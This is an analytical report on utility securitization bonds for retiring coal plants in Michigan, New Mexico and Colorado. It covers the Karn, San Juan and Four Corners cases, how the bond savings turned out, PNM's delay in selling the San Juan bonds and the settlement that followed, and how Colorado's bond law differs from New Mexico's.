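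Citigroup also refused to show the Attorney General the model behind its payment schedule, calling it proprietary. Coppola urged the commission to reject the application unless someone could check the figures, and said the 90-day deadline left no time to force disclosure. The commission approved the bonds without the model. This probably did little harm, because the published figures are enough for a rough check. Treating the bonds as a $702.8 million loan at 1.776 percent, with level yearly payments for eight years, gives a saving within about $2 million of the company's $126 million and a break-even rate very close to its 6.829 percent. But a correct payment schedule does not protect against a poor price on the day of the sale, when Citigroup's two roles could conflict.

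### Eight years or 14

The Attorney General and ABATE, an association of large industrial customers, both wanted 14-year bonds. By Consumers Energy's own figures, at a forecast rate of 2.175 percent, the longer bonds would save $182.5 million in present value instead of $126 million, and the yearly charge would be 38 percent lower. Customers would pay $187 million less over the first five years.

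Consumers preferred eight years, the time the units would otherwise have kept running. Customers would pay $62.2 million less in interest, and people who moved to the area in the 2030s would not be paying for a coal plant that had closed years before. The company also had its own reasons. Wehner said longer bonds would make Consumers look more indebted, because Moody's counts them as company debt, and that the company would then no longer plan to split the proceeds evenly between paying down debt and equity. The Attorney General's lawyers accused the company of choosing the term that suited it best.

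The commission chose eight-year bonds, citing the lower interest and fairness to later customers. It added that customers would soon be paying for a great deal of new clean energy and grid equipment. The choice was reasonable because the larger saving from the 14-year bonds came from discounting later payments at the utility's 7.4 percent cost of capital.

### Was 7.4 percent the right comparison?

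Gorman disputed that the bonds would save customers money. Act 142 requires the bonds to cost less than "conventional financing methods," which Consumers took to mean its usual mix of debt and equity, at 7.4 percent. Gorman proposed financing most of the balance with an ordinary utility bond at 3.15 percent and the rest with about $55 million in deferred taxes. Customers have already paid these taxes through their rates, but the utility does not yet owe them to the government, so it can use the money without paying interest. He calculated that this would cost customers $563.0 million in present value, slightly less than the $565.2 million that Consumers estimated for the ratepayer-backed bonds.

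Myers replied that the deferred taxes were already lowering customers' rates. She said Gorman's plan would move that free money from one part of the company's finances to another, saving customers nothing overall. Without it, his plan only replaced a bond at 1.776 percent with one at 3.15 percent. She also warned that if opponents could invent a new form of conventional financing in each case, no bonds would ever pass the test. The commission agreed that the company's usual financing mix was the right comparison, as it had in earlier cases.

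Myers was right about the taxes. But Gorman's plan saved almost as much because most of the saving comes from replacing shareholders' money with debt, which an ordinary bond for the whole amount would also do. His comparison leaves out how so much extra debt would affect Consumers' credit.

### The bonds sold at three times the forecast rate

Consumers planned to sell the bonds around April 1, 2023, more than two years after the order. Gorman warned that interest rates could be considerably higher by then and wanted the company to apply 12 to 18 months later, when it could make a better forecast. The commission refused to delay the case. It said an early order left time for appeals and let the company sell the bonds when market conditions were favorable.

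Interest rates rose, as Gorman had warned they might. The bonds that Consumers sold in December 2023 pay an average of about 5.3 percent, estimated from the principal and interest due since then. The table compares the savings the company forecast with estimated savings from the bonds it sold and from the same bonds at the interest rate it forecast in 2020. Both estimates use the actual repayment period, which ends in September 2030, and account for upfront and running costs.

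| | Forecast in 2020 | Bonds sold in 2023 | Same bonds at the 2020 forecast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $702.8 million | $646 million | $646 million |
| Average interest rate | 1.776% | about 5.3% | 1.776% |
| Total interest | about $55 million | about $130 million | about $42 million |
| Saving, discounted at 7.4% | $126 million | about $30 million | about $100 million |

Customers saved roughly a quarter of what the company had forecast. Higher interest rates account for about $70 million of the shortfall, or close to $90 million in undiscounted payments. The rest comes mainly from borrowing less for a shorter time. The balance had shrunk by the end of 2023, probably because customers kept paying depreciation until the sale. The estimate assumes that ordinary rates would still have included a 7.4 percent cost of capital, and each tenth of a percentage point change in that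 figure changes the estimated saving by about $2 million.

Whether the wait caused this loss depends on when Consumers could have sold the bonds. The delay from April to December 2023 probably mattered little, since an Indiana utility's bonds that year also paid just over 5 percent. A sale in 2021 might have gotten a much lower interest rate. The order let Consumers sell bonds for four and a half years after it became final and did not require the company to wait for the units to close. But Hemlock appealed, which would have complicated an early sale, and the order capped the bonds at the balance expected for April 2023. Any balance above that would have stayed in ordinary electric rates.

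Applying later, as Gorman wanted, would not have made the bonds cheaper. The commission would have had a more realistic forecast, but the bonds would still have passed its test, because 5.3 percent is well below 6.829 percent. Choosing a 14-year term would not have locked in the low 2020 rates that were part of Coppola's case for it, because the company planned to sell the bonds in 2023. At 5.3 percent, 14-year bonds would have cost customers about $285 million in interest, more than twice what they will pay on the shorter ones.

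### What customers pay

From October 2025 through September 2026, households paid a Karn charge of 0.405 cents per kilowatt-hour, down from 0.456 cents the year before. At the lower rate, the charge was about $2.66 a month for a home using 658 kilowatt-hours a month, the average that Citigroup's witness used in 2020.

The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Order* (2025) approving that charge shows how the true-up works. Consumers needed $115.9 million for the coming year's principal, interest and fees. In the previous period it had collected $124.7 million against costs of $120.9 million, which included $5.3 million to keep enough cash on hand. It subtracted the $3.8 million surplus and set the new charge to raise $112.1 million. The commission's staff checked the arithmetic, and the commission approved the charge about six weeks after the company first filed it.

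Unpaid bills have been a small problem. Consumers Energy's *Monthly Servicer's Certificate* (2026) for May reports year-to-date write-offs of 0.58 percent of billed revenue for households and 0.11 percent for other customers. The company passed on $34.8 million from February through May.

Households pay a higher charge per kilowatt-hour than most factories. They buy about 37 percent of the electricity subject to the charge but cover 46 percent of the cost, because the commission divides the cost according to each group's share of generating-capacity costs. Some large industrial customers pay less than half the household rate.

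ABATE worried that if a big customer left, the charge would rise for the rest of its group. If half of a group's demand disappeared, the charge for the remaining customers would double until the next rate case reset the shares. ABATE proposed limiting such increases to about 11 percent and spreading the rest over other groups, as Texas does. Douglas Jester, a witness for the Attorney General and a consumer group, called this one-sided. He said households used more electricity during the pandemic and would have paid more than their share of such a charge, and ABATE's plan offered them nothing in return. The commission rejected the limit. Consumers Energy had argued that each use of it would need a full hearing.

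The parties also disagreed about the credit that stops customers from paying for Karn twice. The Attorney General and Hemlock wanted it to include the upkeep and property taxes that the company would save by closing the units. Consumers Energy said its ordinary rates would already reflect the May 2023 closure. The commission limited the credit to the cost of the balance, so customers depend on the company's rate cases to pass on the other savings.

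### Hemlock's attempt to avoid the charge

Hemlock Semiconductor makes polysilicon, the purified silicon used in computer chips and solar panels, and uses a lot of electricity. It had negotiated a 20-year contract with Consumers, starting in January 2021, under a state law meant to keep large industrial customers. The contract based the price of power on the cost of one gas plant, at Zeeland. Since that price included nothing for Karn, Hemlock argued that it should not have to pay the Karn charge, which would cost it about $42 million over eight years.

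Its consultant Amanda Alderson pointed out that the company's $126 million saving was a net figure. Under Consumers' plan, Hemlock would lose $28 million in present value and everyone else would gain $154 million. Hemlock's lawyers said the commission had never before approved bonds knowing that they would harm a particular customer.

Consumers answered that Hemlock was still a full-service customer, drawing power from the whole system, and that the contract used Zeeland only to calculate Hemlock's price. The contract also required Hemlock to pay applicable surcharges, including the charge for the 2014 coal bonds, which Hemlock had agreed to keep paying. Hemlock replied that agreeing to pay one known charge didn't commit it to every later one.

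The commission's staff took no side on the main question. Nicholas Revere, a staff manager, said it had two reasonable answers. One was that Hemlock would not have paid for Karn without the bonds, so perhaps the bonds should not change that. The other was that Karn had served Hemlock for years, and customers who used the plant should finish paying for it where possible.

The commission ruled that the charge was an applicable surcharge under the contract. It also held that the law requires a benefit to customers as a whole, not to each one. It denied Hemlock the bill credit because Hemlock's rate contained no Karn costs to remove. Hemlock appealed and lost. In the year to September 2026, the charge for Hemlock's contract rate was 0.192 cents per kilowatt-hour, set to raise about $5.3 million.

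Hemlock had a fair complaint. The usual defense of these bonds is that they refinance what customers already owe, and the staff accepted that Hemlock would have owed nothing for Karn under ordinary ratemaking. The commission had also exempted existing customers of competing suppliers, some of whom had presumably used Karn's power. But Hemlock had signed a contract with a broad surcharge clause, and exempting it would have raised the charge for everyone else.

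### The Palisades contract

Consumers also planned to use ratepayer-backed bonds to get out of a power contract, but it never sold them. In 2007 it sold the Palisades nuclear plant to Entergy and agreed to buy the plant's power for 15 years. In late 2016 the two companies agreed to end the contract in 2018, four years early, and Entergy planned to close the plant. Consumers would pay Entergy $172 million, and Consumers asked the commission to let it recover the money through the bonds.

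In September 2017 the commission approved bonds, but allowed only $136.6 million for the payment to Entergy. The companies called off the deal within days. Consumers Energy kept buying the power until the contract ended in 2022, and Entergy closed the plant that May. A later owner, Holtec, has been working to restart it.

Entergy owned Palisades, so Consumers' customers had no undepreciated balance there to refinance. They had four more years of payments under the power contract, and the buyout would save them money only if replacement power was cheap enough. The case for the bonds therefore depended on a forecast of power prices, as it had with the stranded costs of the 1990s.

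The commission's $35 million cut had a much larger effect than its $14.5 million cut at Karn. Someone would have had to absorb the $35 million, and neither company had to go ahead. The 2019 settlement already required the Karn units to close.

### The other coal bonds

Consumers sold its first coal bonds, worth $378 million, in 2014. They covered seven units at its Cobb, Weadock and Whiting plants, most of which dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The units closed in 2016. The Attorney General later cited the bonds' 14-year term in arguing against the eight-year term the company preferred for Karn.

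DTE Electric, which serves the Detroit area, sold about $236 million of bonds in 2022 and about $602 million in 2023. The first sale covered its River Rouge coal plant and the second its St. Clair and Trenton Channel plants, but both also paid for tree trimming along power lines, so the totals overstate what customers owed on coal. In 2016, years before it applied for either set of bonds, DTE announced that it would close all three plants by 2023. The bonds therefore probably did not prompt the closures, though they may have made them cheaper for customers.

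## New Mexico: San Juan financed, Four Corners refused

Michigan's commission cut $14.5 million from the bonds for the Karn coal units. New Mexico's Energy Transition Act of 2019 leaves regulators much less room to reduce the amount. It entitles a utility that abandons a qualifying coal plant to bonds for the plant's full undepreciated balance, plus the cost of cleaning up the site and helping workers. Only two plants qualify, San Juan and Four Corners. Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), the state's largest electric utility, owned shares of both when the Act passed.

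PNM closed San Juan in 2022 but waited 13 months to sell the bonds, while customers kept paying for the plant in their ordinary rates. PNM also wanted bonds for its share of Four Corners, which would keep running under another owner, and the commission refused.

### What the Act provides

Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham signed the Act on March 22, 2019, as part of a larger bill that also requires all retail electricity in the state to come from carbon-free sources by 2045. The bill also required a state board to limit carbon dioxide from large coal plants, starting in 2023, to a level most of them cannot meet.

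Mayer Brown's *Utility Tariff Bonds for Coal Plant Retirements in New Mexico* (2019) describes the bond provisions as much like those in other states, with the usual pledge and true-up, but with a broad definition of the costs that bonds can cover. Those costs include severance, job training, and payments to three state funds for displaced workers, economic development and Indian affairs. The bonds can last up to 25 years, ten more than Michigan allows.

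The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission has a narrow role. It approved the San Juan bonds in April 2020 in its *Final Order on Request for Issuance of a Financing Order*, which adopts two hearing examiners' explanation of the Act. Under the Act, PNM only has to "identify" the costs it wants to finance. If its application is missing something, the commission must say what, and once PNM makes the change, the commission must approve the bonds. The commission has six months to act, or nine with an extension, and if it misses the deadline, the application counts as approved. Opponents have ten days to appeal, instead of the usual 30.

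The commission keeps some control over cleanup costs. The bonds cover an estimate, and PNM later settles any difference with customers through its ordinary rates. The commission can then refuse costs it finds unreasonable. But that review excludes spending the commission approved in earlier cases, which would include most of the undepreciated balance.

To get bonds, PNM also needed the commission's permission to abandon the plant. State law already required permission before a utility gave up any of its facilities. But a utility can give up its share of a plant while the plant keeps running, and the Act did not make clear whether that was enough to qualify for bonds.

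### The bailout charge and the court challenges

New Energy Economy, an advocacy group in Santa Fe, called the Act a "blank check." ILSR (2019), a think tank that favors locally owned energy, shared that concern, objecting that the Act took away regulators' power to disallow unwise spending on an aging plant. Mariel Nanasi of New Energy Economy also warned against letting PNM own the replacement plants. Her analysis suggested that renewable power from utility-owned plants would cost 50 percent more than power bought through competitive bids. PNM later proposed to buy the output of two solar farms, totaling 350 megawatts, and to own 280 megawatts of gas units and 70 megawatts of batteries.

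Environmental groups were divided. The Sierra Club, Western Resource Advocates and the Coalition for Clean Affordable Energy defended the San Juan bonds before the commission. The main argument for the bonds, given in Western Resource Advocates' *PNM Drops State Supreme Court Appeal*, is that they pay for aid to workers and communities that lose a plant. Supporters could also cite PNM's forecast that a household using 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay a bond charge of $1.90 and still save $6.87 on a monthly bill of $73.25.

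That forecast does not address the critics' objection that the Act stopped the commission from making shareholders bear part of the loss. The $6.87 combines the effects of closing San Juan, replacing its power and refinancing the balance, so customers would have saved some of it without a guarantee that PNM would recover the full balance. If the commission had disallowed a tenth of the $283 million balance, customers would have owed $28 million less, though nobody knows whether it would have done so.

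The first court fight was over whether the Act applied to San Juan. The state constitution bars the legislature from changing the parties' rights in a pending case, and the commission had opened a case on San Juan in January 2019, two months before the Act became law. The commission's order gave PNM until March 1 to file its plan for leaving the plant. PNM asked the state supreme court to block the order, expressly to delay the filing until the Act took effect in June. The court suspended the order, then lifted the suspension on June 26, after the Act had taken effect. PNM applied under the Act five days later.

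The commission's hearing examiners took evidence on what would happen with and without the Act. In December 2019 the governor, the state House and the president of the Navajo Nation asked the state supreme court to step in. The following month the court ordered the commission to apply the Act.

New Energy Economy and Citizens for Fair Rates and the Environment then challenged the Act itself. They had argued before the commission that it usurped the commission's constitutional job of regulating utilities, gave opponents too little chance to contest costs, and was special legislation. The commission left most of these arguments to the courts. *NM Supreme Court affirms financing order for utility's abandonment* (New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts, 2022) reports that in January 2022 the supreme court unanimously rejected the constitutional challenges and upheld the San Juan order.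 The New Mexico Legislature's *Ratepayer Relief Act*, a bill to repeal the Energy Transition Act and set new rules for such bonds, also failed, and the Energy Transition Act was still in force when PNM sold its bonds.

### The San Juan financing order

San Juan had four coal units, built in the 1970s and early 1980s, and originally nine owners. Two units closed under an earlier deal over pollution controls. The owners' agreement and the coal contract for the other two ran out in mid-2022, and in 2018 four of the five remaining owners announced they would leave then. PNM gave notice on June 29, 2018, almost nine months before the Act became law, so it chose to leave before it had any legal right to the bonds. It still needed the commission's permission and had no guarantee of recovering the balance.

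Customers still owed so much partly because the depreciation schedule had changed. In 2005 PNM asked to extend it from 2023 to 2053 because it had upgraded and replaced turbine and boiler parts. A longer schedule lowers customers' yearly payments but leaves more of the cost unpaid if the plant closes early.

PNM applied for the bonds on July 1, 2019. The commission approved the full amount on April 1, 2020.

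| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Undepreciated balance on PNM's share | $283.0 million |
| Dismantling the plant and restoring the coal mine | $28.6 million |
| Severance and job training for plant and mine workers | $20.0 million |
| State funds for displaced workers, economic development and Indian affairs | $19.8 million |
| Legal and bond-sale costs | $8.7 million |
| Total | $360.1 million |

The Attorney General wanted to cut $5.4 million from the severance and training money. New Energy Economy wanted environmental audits before the commission approved any cleanup money. It also objected to PNM's plan to leave the plant standing for about 25 years before demolishing it. The commission answered that pollution was a matter for other agencies and that it could review any extra cleanup spending later.

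New Energy Economy also questioned how PNM would sell the bonds. The Act requires PNM to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the lowest charges that market conditions allow. PNM's witness, Charles Atkins of Guggenheim Securities, promised the lowest "market-clearing" interest rate, but the group argued that this could mean any rate at which the bonds would sell. Fichera has the same worry about underwriters' incentives. New Energy Economy offered no expert testimony on this point, however, and the commission accepted Atkins's evidence.

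The commission did overrule PNM on the timing of the rate cut. PNM wanted to remove the plant's capital costs from ordinary rates as soon as the bond charge began, but keep collecting the plant's operating costs and taxes until a later rate case. The commission ordered PNM to remove all of these costs when the bond charge began.

That protected customers from paying for San Juan twice, but it meant the rate cut would start with the bond charge rather than with the closure. Under the order, PNM was expected to sell the bonds shortly after leaving the plant, an exit then planned for July 1, 2022. If PNM delayed the sale, its old rates would stay in place and customers would keep paying for San Juan.

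The order also left open whether San Juan would close. The city of Farmington, which owned about 5 percent, hoped to take over the other shares and install equipment to capture the plant's carbon dioxide. Two other participants in the plant asked the commission to make PNM show how it would protect customers if that happened. The commission said their concern had some merit but that the project was too uncertain to plan around. It allowed PNM to abandon its share and did not block Farmington's plan.

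### Closed, but still in customers' rates

Farmington's plan did not keep the plant open. PNM permanently shut Unit 1 on June 30, 2022, and Unit 4 on September 30. By then it had decided to delay issuing the bonds until January 2024, when it expected new rates to take effect.

Western Resource Advocates and two other groups had asked the commission in February 2022 to enforce the financing order. The commission ruled for them on June 29, the day before Unit 1 closed. PNM's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023) reports that the commission found the delay violated both the Act and the financing order. San Juan made up $98.3 million a year of PNM's rates, and the commission ordered PNM to credit customers for it immediately, about $128 million in all. The commission also ordered PNM to report interest rates on the closing dates and on the date it eventually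 sold the bonds, so it could decide in the next rate case whether waiting had been prudent.

PNM appealed the next day. It began paying the credits at the end of July and had paid $1.2 million when the state supreme court suspended them on September 2. In November the court extended the suspension until the end of the appeal, and customers kept paying for the closed plant.

The parties to the appeal disputed whether the commission could interpret its irrevocable financing order in a way that limited PNM's right to sell the bonds, since there were no bondholders to protect yet. Other bond laws could face the same question. While the case was pending, Attorney General Raúl Torrez went further and asked the commission to declare that PNM had waited too long and could no longer sell the bonds. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, two of the Act's sponsors backed him and accused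 PNM of depriving customers of $130 million in rate relief.

This put pressure on PNM to settle. Investors would be reluctant to buy bonds that a court might rule PNM had no authority to issue. If PNM lost the right to sell them, it would presumably have to recover the balance through ordinary rates, without the Act's guarantee.

### The 2023 settlement

PNM reached a settlement in August 2023 with the Attorney General, the commission's staff, and consumer and environmental groups. The commission approved it on September 21. PNM agreed to credit customers $115 million over 12 months, in addition to the $1.2 million it had already paid. Western Resource Advocates estimated that this would lower monthly bills by an average of 11 percent for a year.

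In return, the other parties accepted PNM's right to sell up to $360.1 million of bonds, and the commission dropped its review of whether the delay had been prudent. PNM could not charge customers for the legal costs of the dispute. The supreme court never ruled on whether PNM was allowed to wait.

The settlement also protected customers from part of the rise in interest rates. If the bonds paid more than 5.5 percent on average, PNM would refund the difference. This limited the rate customers would bear, not the rate investors could receive, although the New Mexico Department of Justice called it a cap. The state had pledged not to reduce the bond charge, so the parties kept the refund separate. Customers pay the full charge to bondholders, and PNM pays the refund from its own money. If the average rate was between 5.5 and 6 percent, PNM would add the present value of the whole refund to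 the settlement credit. Above 6 percent, it would pay the refund over the life of the bonds.

### What the delay cost, and who bore it

PNM's special-purpose entity priced $343.2 million of bonds on November 7, 2023. According to PNM Energy Transition Bond Company I's *Free Writing Prospectus, dated November 7, 2023* (2023), $175 million of the bonds pay 5.643 percent and end in 2040, and the other $168.2 million pay 6.028 percent and end in 2048. The average rate, weighted by amount, is 5.83 percent. Consumers Energy sold the Karn bonds a month later at about 5.3 percent, but those last less than seven years. On PNM's schedule, customers will pay about $315 million in interest, almost as much as the amount borrowed.

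Because the average was above 5.5 percent, PNM owed customers a refund. If the bonds had level payments for 25 years, the extra interest would come to about $0.8 million a year, or roughly $11 million in present value. PNM has since combined the settlement credit and an "excess interest rate credit" into one item in its rate book.

The table estimates how the delay affected customers, compared with a sale when Unit 4 closed, using the settlement's 5.5 percent discount rate.

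| Effect on customers | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Paying for San Juan after the units closed | −$128 million |
| Credits from PNM | +$116 million |
| Waiting about a year for the credits, without interest | −$6 million |
| Starting the bond payments 13 months later | +$20 million |
| Paying a higher interest rate, up to 5.5 percent | −$33 million for each percentage point |

The first four rows roughly cancel out. Customers recovered about nine-tenths of what the commission had ordered PNM to return, and they gained from starting the bond payments late, because the settlement did not let PNM add anything to the bonds for the delay. Their lasting loss came from interest rates. If PNM could have sold the bonds at 4.5 percent in 2022, customers would have paid about $2.4 million a year less than they would at 5.5 percent, or $61 million less over 25 years. The true loss could be larger or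 smaller. PNM gave the commission interest rates for the closing dates, but the settlement ended the review that would have used them.

Shareholders lost money too. PNM gave back most of what it had collected for the closed plant, waited an extra 13 months for the bond money, and paid the interest refund and its own legal bills. The credits went to people who were customers after the settlement, so anyone who had paid for San Juan after it closed and then moved away got nothing back.

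The delay undermines a widely quoted saving. RMI's *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025) credits the San Juan bonds and new renewable power with saving PNM's customers nearly $80 million in 2023, and the average household $6.87 a month. But PNM forecast the $6.87 before the commission approved the bonds, and it did not sell them until November 2023. For most of that year, customers were still paying for the closed plant.

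The bond charge has stayed close to the forecast. Since November 2025, PNM has charged most households $1.85 a month. Those using more than 900 kilowatt-hours pay $4.02, compared with a forecast of $4.97. A $2.9 million surplus from earlier collections helped keep the charge down. As in Michigan, households cover a larger share of the cost (52 percent) than of the electricity purchases in PNM's calculation (about 37 percent). This is because PNM divides the charge by each group's share of demand at peak times. Intel pays about $132,000 a month. Meta pays nothing because the formula assigns none of the cost to the special renewable-energy rate under which it buys power.

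### The money for workers and communities

The Act gives the three state funds a percentage of the bond proceeds, so PNM's delay would have held up their money until late 2023. In June 2022 the commission prevented this by ordering PNM to pay in advance. PNM paid the state agencies in full on July 28, two months before Unit 4 closed. In March it had already provided $8.88 million for severance and job training for workers at the San Juan mine. In August PNM told the commission that it owed nothing more under those parts of the Act.

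The money therefore reached the agencies on time. PNM's filings do not show how much of it the agencies have spent or whether displaced workers found new jobs.

PNM advanced the money and reimbursed itself from the bond proceeds, and its customers repay the bonds with interest until 2048. The financing order included $39.8 million in aid to workers and communities, about 11 percent of the total. A state could pay for the same aid from taxes, which would spread the cost beyond one utility's customers. Including it in the bonds meant legislators did not have to find the money in the state budget.

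### Four Corners: selling a share instead of closing a plant

PNM owns 13 percent of Four Corners, a 1,540-megawatt coal plant near Fruitland. In January 2021 it asked to transfer that share at the end of 2024 to the Navajo Transitional Energy Company, or NTEC, which owns the mine that supplies the plant. It also asked for bonds under the Act to recover its costs. The plant would have kept running, but according to NM Political Report, the deal would have put PNM on course to stop using coal by 2025. PNM said the deal would also bring economic benefits to the region.

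Selling PNM's share of the plant would have affected the utility's customers much as closing the plant would. They would have stopped paying to run it, started paying for replacement power and repaid the bonds. PNM's analysis found that they would save money in most cases. But a sale could do very little for the climate, because the coal plant could go on producing the same power for someone else while PNM built or bought 200 megawatts of new supply.

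The choice of buyer made this more likely, because NTEC, as a mine owner, earned money from the coal the plant burned and so had more reason than PNM to keep Four Corners open. The Sierra Club's *New Mexico Supreme Court Upholds Denial* (2023) describes documents in which NTEC said it wanted PNM's share to burn coal for as long as possible and to block efforts to close the plant. According to the Sierra Club, NTEC also persuaded PNM to change contracts so that the other owners would owe it penalties if they closed the plant early. The Sierra Club opposed the deal in court, but if its account of the documents is right, the sale would have made closure harder.

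A hearing examiner recommended approving both the sale and the bonds. The commission rejected them in December 2021, mainly because of the replacement power, not because the plant would keep running. The Act lets a utility seek approval of new power sources later if its first application "identifies adequate potential new resources." PNM had relied on a model with "generic placeholders," based partly on bids from 2017 to replace San Juan. By the hearings it had new bids to replace Four Corners but identified none of them. The commission wanted to see those bids, especially since some of San Juan's replacement projects were running late. It also faulted PNM for leaving out an analysis of ways to exit the plant that it had promised in an earlier case.

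The state supreme court unanimously upheld the refusal on July 6, 2023, in *Public Service Company of New Mexico v. New Mexico Public Regulation Commission* (Zamora, 2023). PNM had argued that the commission was demanding "actual" resources when the Act requires only "potential" ones. The court read the order as a request for the bids PNM was already considering, not for its final choice. Although nobody had contradicted PNM's evidence, the court found enough support for the commission's decision in testimony from PNM's own witness about the model's limits.

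Neither ruling settled whether a utility can use the Act to sell a coal plant that stays open. The two decisions do not support RMI's claim that later developments made clear that the Act requires retirement. When the commission refused the Four Corners bonds, it invited PNM to apply again with better evidence about replacement power. In the San Juan case, it had approved bonds while Farmington was still trying to keep the plant running. A legislature that wants closures would do better to require them in the law, as RMI says Montana's bond law does.

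The refusal left PNM with its share of Four Corners. Argus Media reported that, after the court's decision, the company said its exit from coal might be delayed until 2031, when the plant is due to close. In January 2024 the commission found that PNM had acted imprudently by staying in the plant after 2016, when its coal contract expired and it could have left, according to the Sierra Club's *New Mexico Commission Finds PNM Acted Unreasonably in Extending its Ownership* (2024).

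That finding could matter if PNM applies for bonds again. PNM had disputed the commission's power to disallow its past investments in Four Corners, and the supreme court did not decide whether the commission has that power. If the Act guarantees the full balance even for spending the commission has found imprudent, "blank check" would be a fair description. In October 2025, PNM's rate book listed a bond charge for San Juan but none for Four Corners.

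## Colorado: a bond law waiting for its first coal plant

Colorado passed its bond law in the same year as New Mexico but promised utilities much less. The Colorado Energy Impact Bond Act of 2019 doesn't guarantee that a utility will recover a closed plant's full undepreciated balance. Utilities can choose whether to apply, and the Colorado Public Utilities Commission can reject an application or change its terms.

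No Colorado utility appears to have issued bonds for a coal plant. Colorado Politics' *Regulators could force Xcel customers to pay for troubled Comanche 3* (2026) used examples from other states to describe the savings from such bonds. In 2026 legislators considered letting the commission order a utility to apply for them, but dropped the idea before passing the bill.

### What the Act allows

The Act covers the costs of retiring a power plant in Colorado, including the plant's undepreciated balance and the cost of dismantling it and restoring the site. It now also covers projects that reduce the damage from wildfires and extreme weather. Investor-owned, city-owned and cooperative utilities can all apply, but a utility that the commission regulates must first get approval to retire the plant.

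*Comparing 2019 Securitization Legislation in Colorado, Montana, and New Mexico* (Lehr and O'Boyle, 2020) describes the test an application must pass. The commission must find that the retirement costs are reasonable and that the bonds are in the public interest. It must also find that the bonds offer customers a substantial and measurable net present value saving, or some other benefit they would not get without the bonds. The bonds must also have a significant likelihood of either lowering customers' overall costs or significantly reducing the effect on their rates.

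The second alternative is much easier to meet, because a long enough bond will reduce almost any rate increase. The Act allows bonds of up to 30 years. In the earlier $100 million example, a 30-year bond at 5 percent would cut the first-year payment from $17.4 million to $6.5 million. But customers would pay $195 million in total, $54 million more than under ordinary rates. The commission can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a shorter bond.

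The commission also has unusual control over the sale. It can oversee how the utility structures, markets and prices the bonds and chooses underwriters. It can hire lawyers and financial advisers who owe loyalty only to the commission and have no stake in the bonds. The utility pays them and can add the cost to the bonds. These rules address the Michigan Attorney General's complaint about Citigroup's two roles in the Karn sale. The Colorado commission chose Saber Partners as an expert adviser in 2023.

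Within six months of a sale, the utility must report what the bonds cost. If it spent more than necessary on upfront costs, the commission can refuse to let it recover the excess. The commission can't do the same for a poor interest rate, so it has to get the rate right before the sale.

### The money for workers and communities

Colorado lets the commission decide whether the bonds should include aid for workers and communities. If they do, the commission can send the money to an outside body, which must receive it by the day the plant stops operating. Legislators also created a state office to help coal communities and gave it $165,000 to get started.

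Under a late compromise, community aid has to match the cost of projects that local voters approved and expected to fund from revenue that the closure reduces. Lehr and O'Boyle warn that this requirement could burden customers so heavily that the bonds become impractical, and they advise other states not to copy it.

Legislators had considered a simpler formula. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2019), written for a separate bill, would have set aside 15 percent of customers' estimated net present value saving. This would have tied the aid to forecast rather than actual savings. For Karn, 15 percent of the forecast saving would have been about $19 million, nearly two-thirds of the roughly $30 million customers actually saved.

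### How the law differs from New Mexico's

| | Colorado | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Investor-owned, city-owned and cooperative utilities | Investor-owned utilities |
| Plants covered | Any retiring power plant in the state | San Juan and Four Corners |
| Amount | Costs the commission finds reasonable | Full undepreciated balance plus cleanup and worker costs, within dollar limits |
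| Commission's choice | May approve, deny or change the application | Must approve a complete application |
| Outside help for the commission | Bond lawyers and financial advisers | Bond lawyers, for up to $300,000 |
| Longest bond | 30 years | 25 years |
| Worker and community aid | Commission decides | Set by law |
| Can the commission order bonds? | No | No |

Colorado's law sets no dollar or percentage limit on the costs that the bonds can cover, but the state's commission can reduce the amount by finding some of the costs unreasonable. New Mexico limits the main costs to $375 million or 150 percent of the undepreciated balance, whichever is lower. PNM's balance at San Juan was $283 million, so the $375 million limit applied. The company's whole request came in below that, so the limit did not reduce what customers owed.

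New Mexico's legislators made most of the decisions about the bonds when they passed the law. Colorado's legislators left those decisions to the commission, which can weigh the evidence on each plant. Lehr and O'Boyle say Colorado's law has the strongest customer protections of the three passed that year and call it a national model. But the commission's discretion makes the bonds less attractive to a utility, which can't know in advance how much the commission will approve.

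New Mexico's law uses the word "abandoning" for what a utility does to a plant, and PNM argued that selling its share of Four Corners counted as abandonment. Colorado's law requires the plant's "retirement," which on a plain reading would rule out a sale to an owner who planned to keep burning coal.

Colorado doesn't require the plant to close before the utility sells the bonds. The financing order sets the timing of the sale, which doesn't have to depend on the closing date, and the utility must cut its ordinary rates when the bond charge begins. A fixed sale date might have prevented a delay like the one at San Juan. But if the utility sold the bonds early and something then kept the plant open, customers would repay the bonds while also paying to run the plant. This could happen in Colorado, where the US Department of Energy has ordered Craig Unit 1 to remain available past its planned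 2025 retirement.

### Why a utility might not apply

The bonds end a utility's return on the plant. If customers owed $100 million for the plant, to be repaid over ten years, and shareholders earning 10 percent had funded half of it, those shareholders would give up $5 million in the first year and a total of $27.5 million over the ten years.

The Act partly compensates a utility by letting it own up to half of the power sources that replace the plant, if it acquires them through competitive bidding and the commission approves.

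This is a weak reason to issue bonds, though, because a utility can often raise money for new plants in other ways. If the commission lets the utility recover the closed plant's balance with a full return, the utility can earn money on both the closed plant and the new one. Bonds are attractive mainly when the utility needs cash or fears that the commission will cut its return or disallow part of the balance.

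Under the Act, the commission can't refuse to let a utility recover retirement costs solely because the utility chose ordinary rates over bonds. The commission could still allow a lower return because a closed plant carries less risk, but not to punish the utility for failing to apply for bonds.

New Mexico's law gave PNM a better reason to apply because it guaranteed the full balance. A Colorado utility must go through a stricter review and may get less money, and the bonds would end its return on the plant. Colorado's protections make the bonds better for customers, but they probably also discourage utilities from using them.

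### Comanche 3

Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt unit near Pueblo, is Colorado's largest coal unit. Its operator, Xcel Energy, plans to close it around 2030. The unit has been unreliable from the start, and was out of service for an average of about 91 days a year in its first decade, according to Colorado Politics.

On August 12, 2025, a major failure shut the unit down again. In April 2026, Xcel expected to have it running by mid-July, about 11 months after the failure. The commission had meanwhile let the neighboring Comanche 2 run for an extra year, through the end of 2026, to help make up for the outage.

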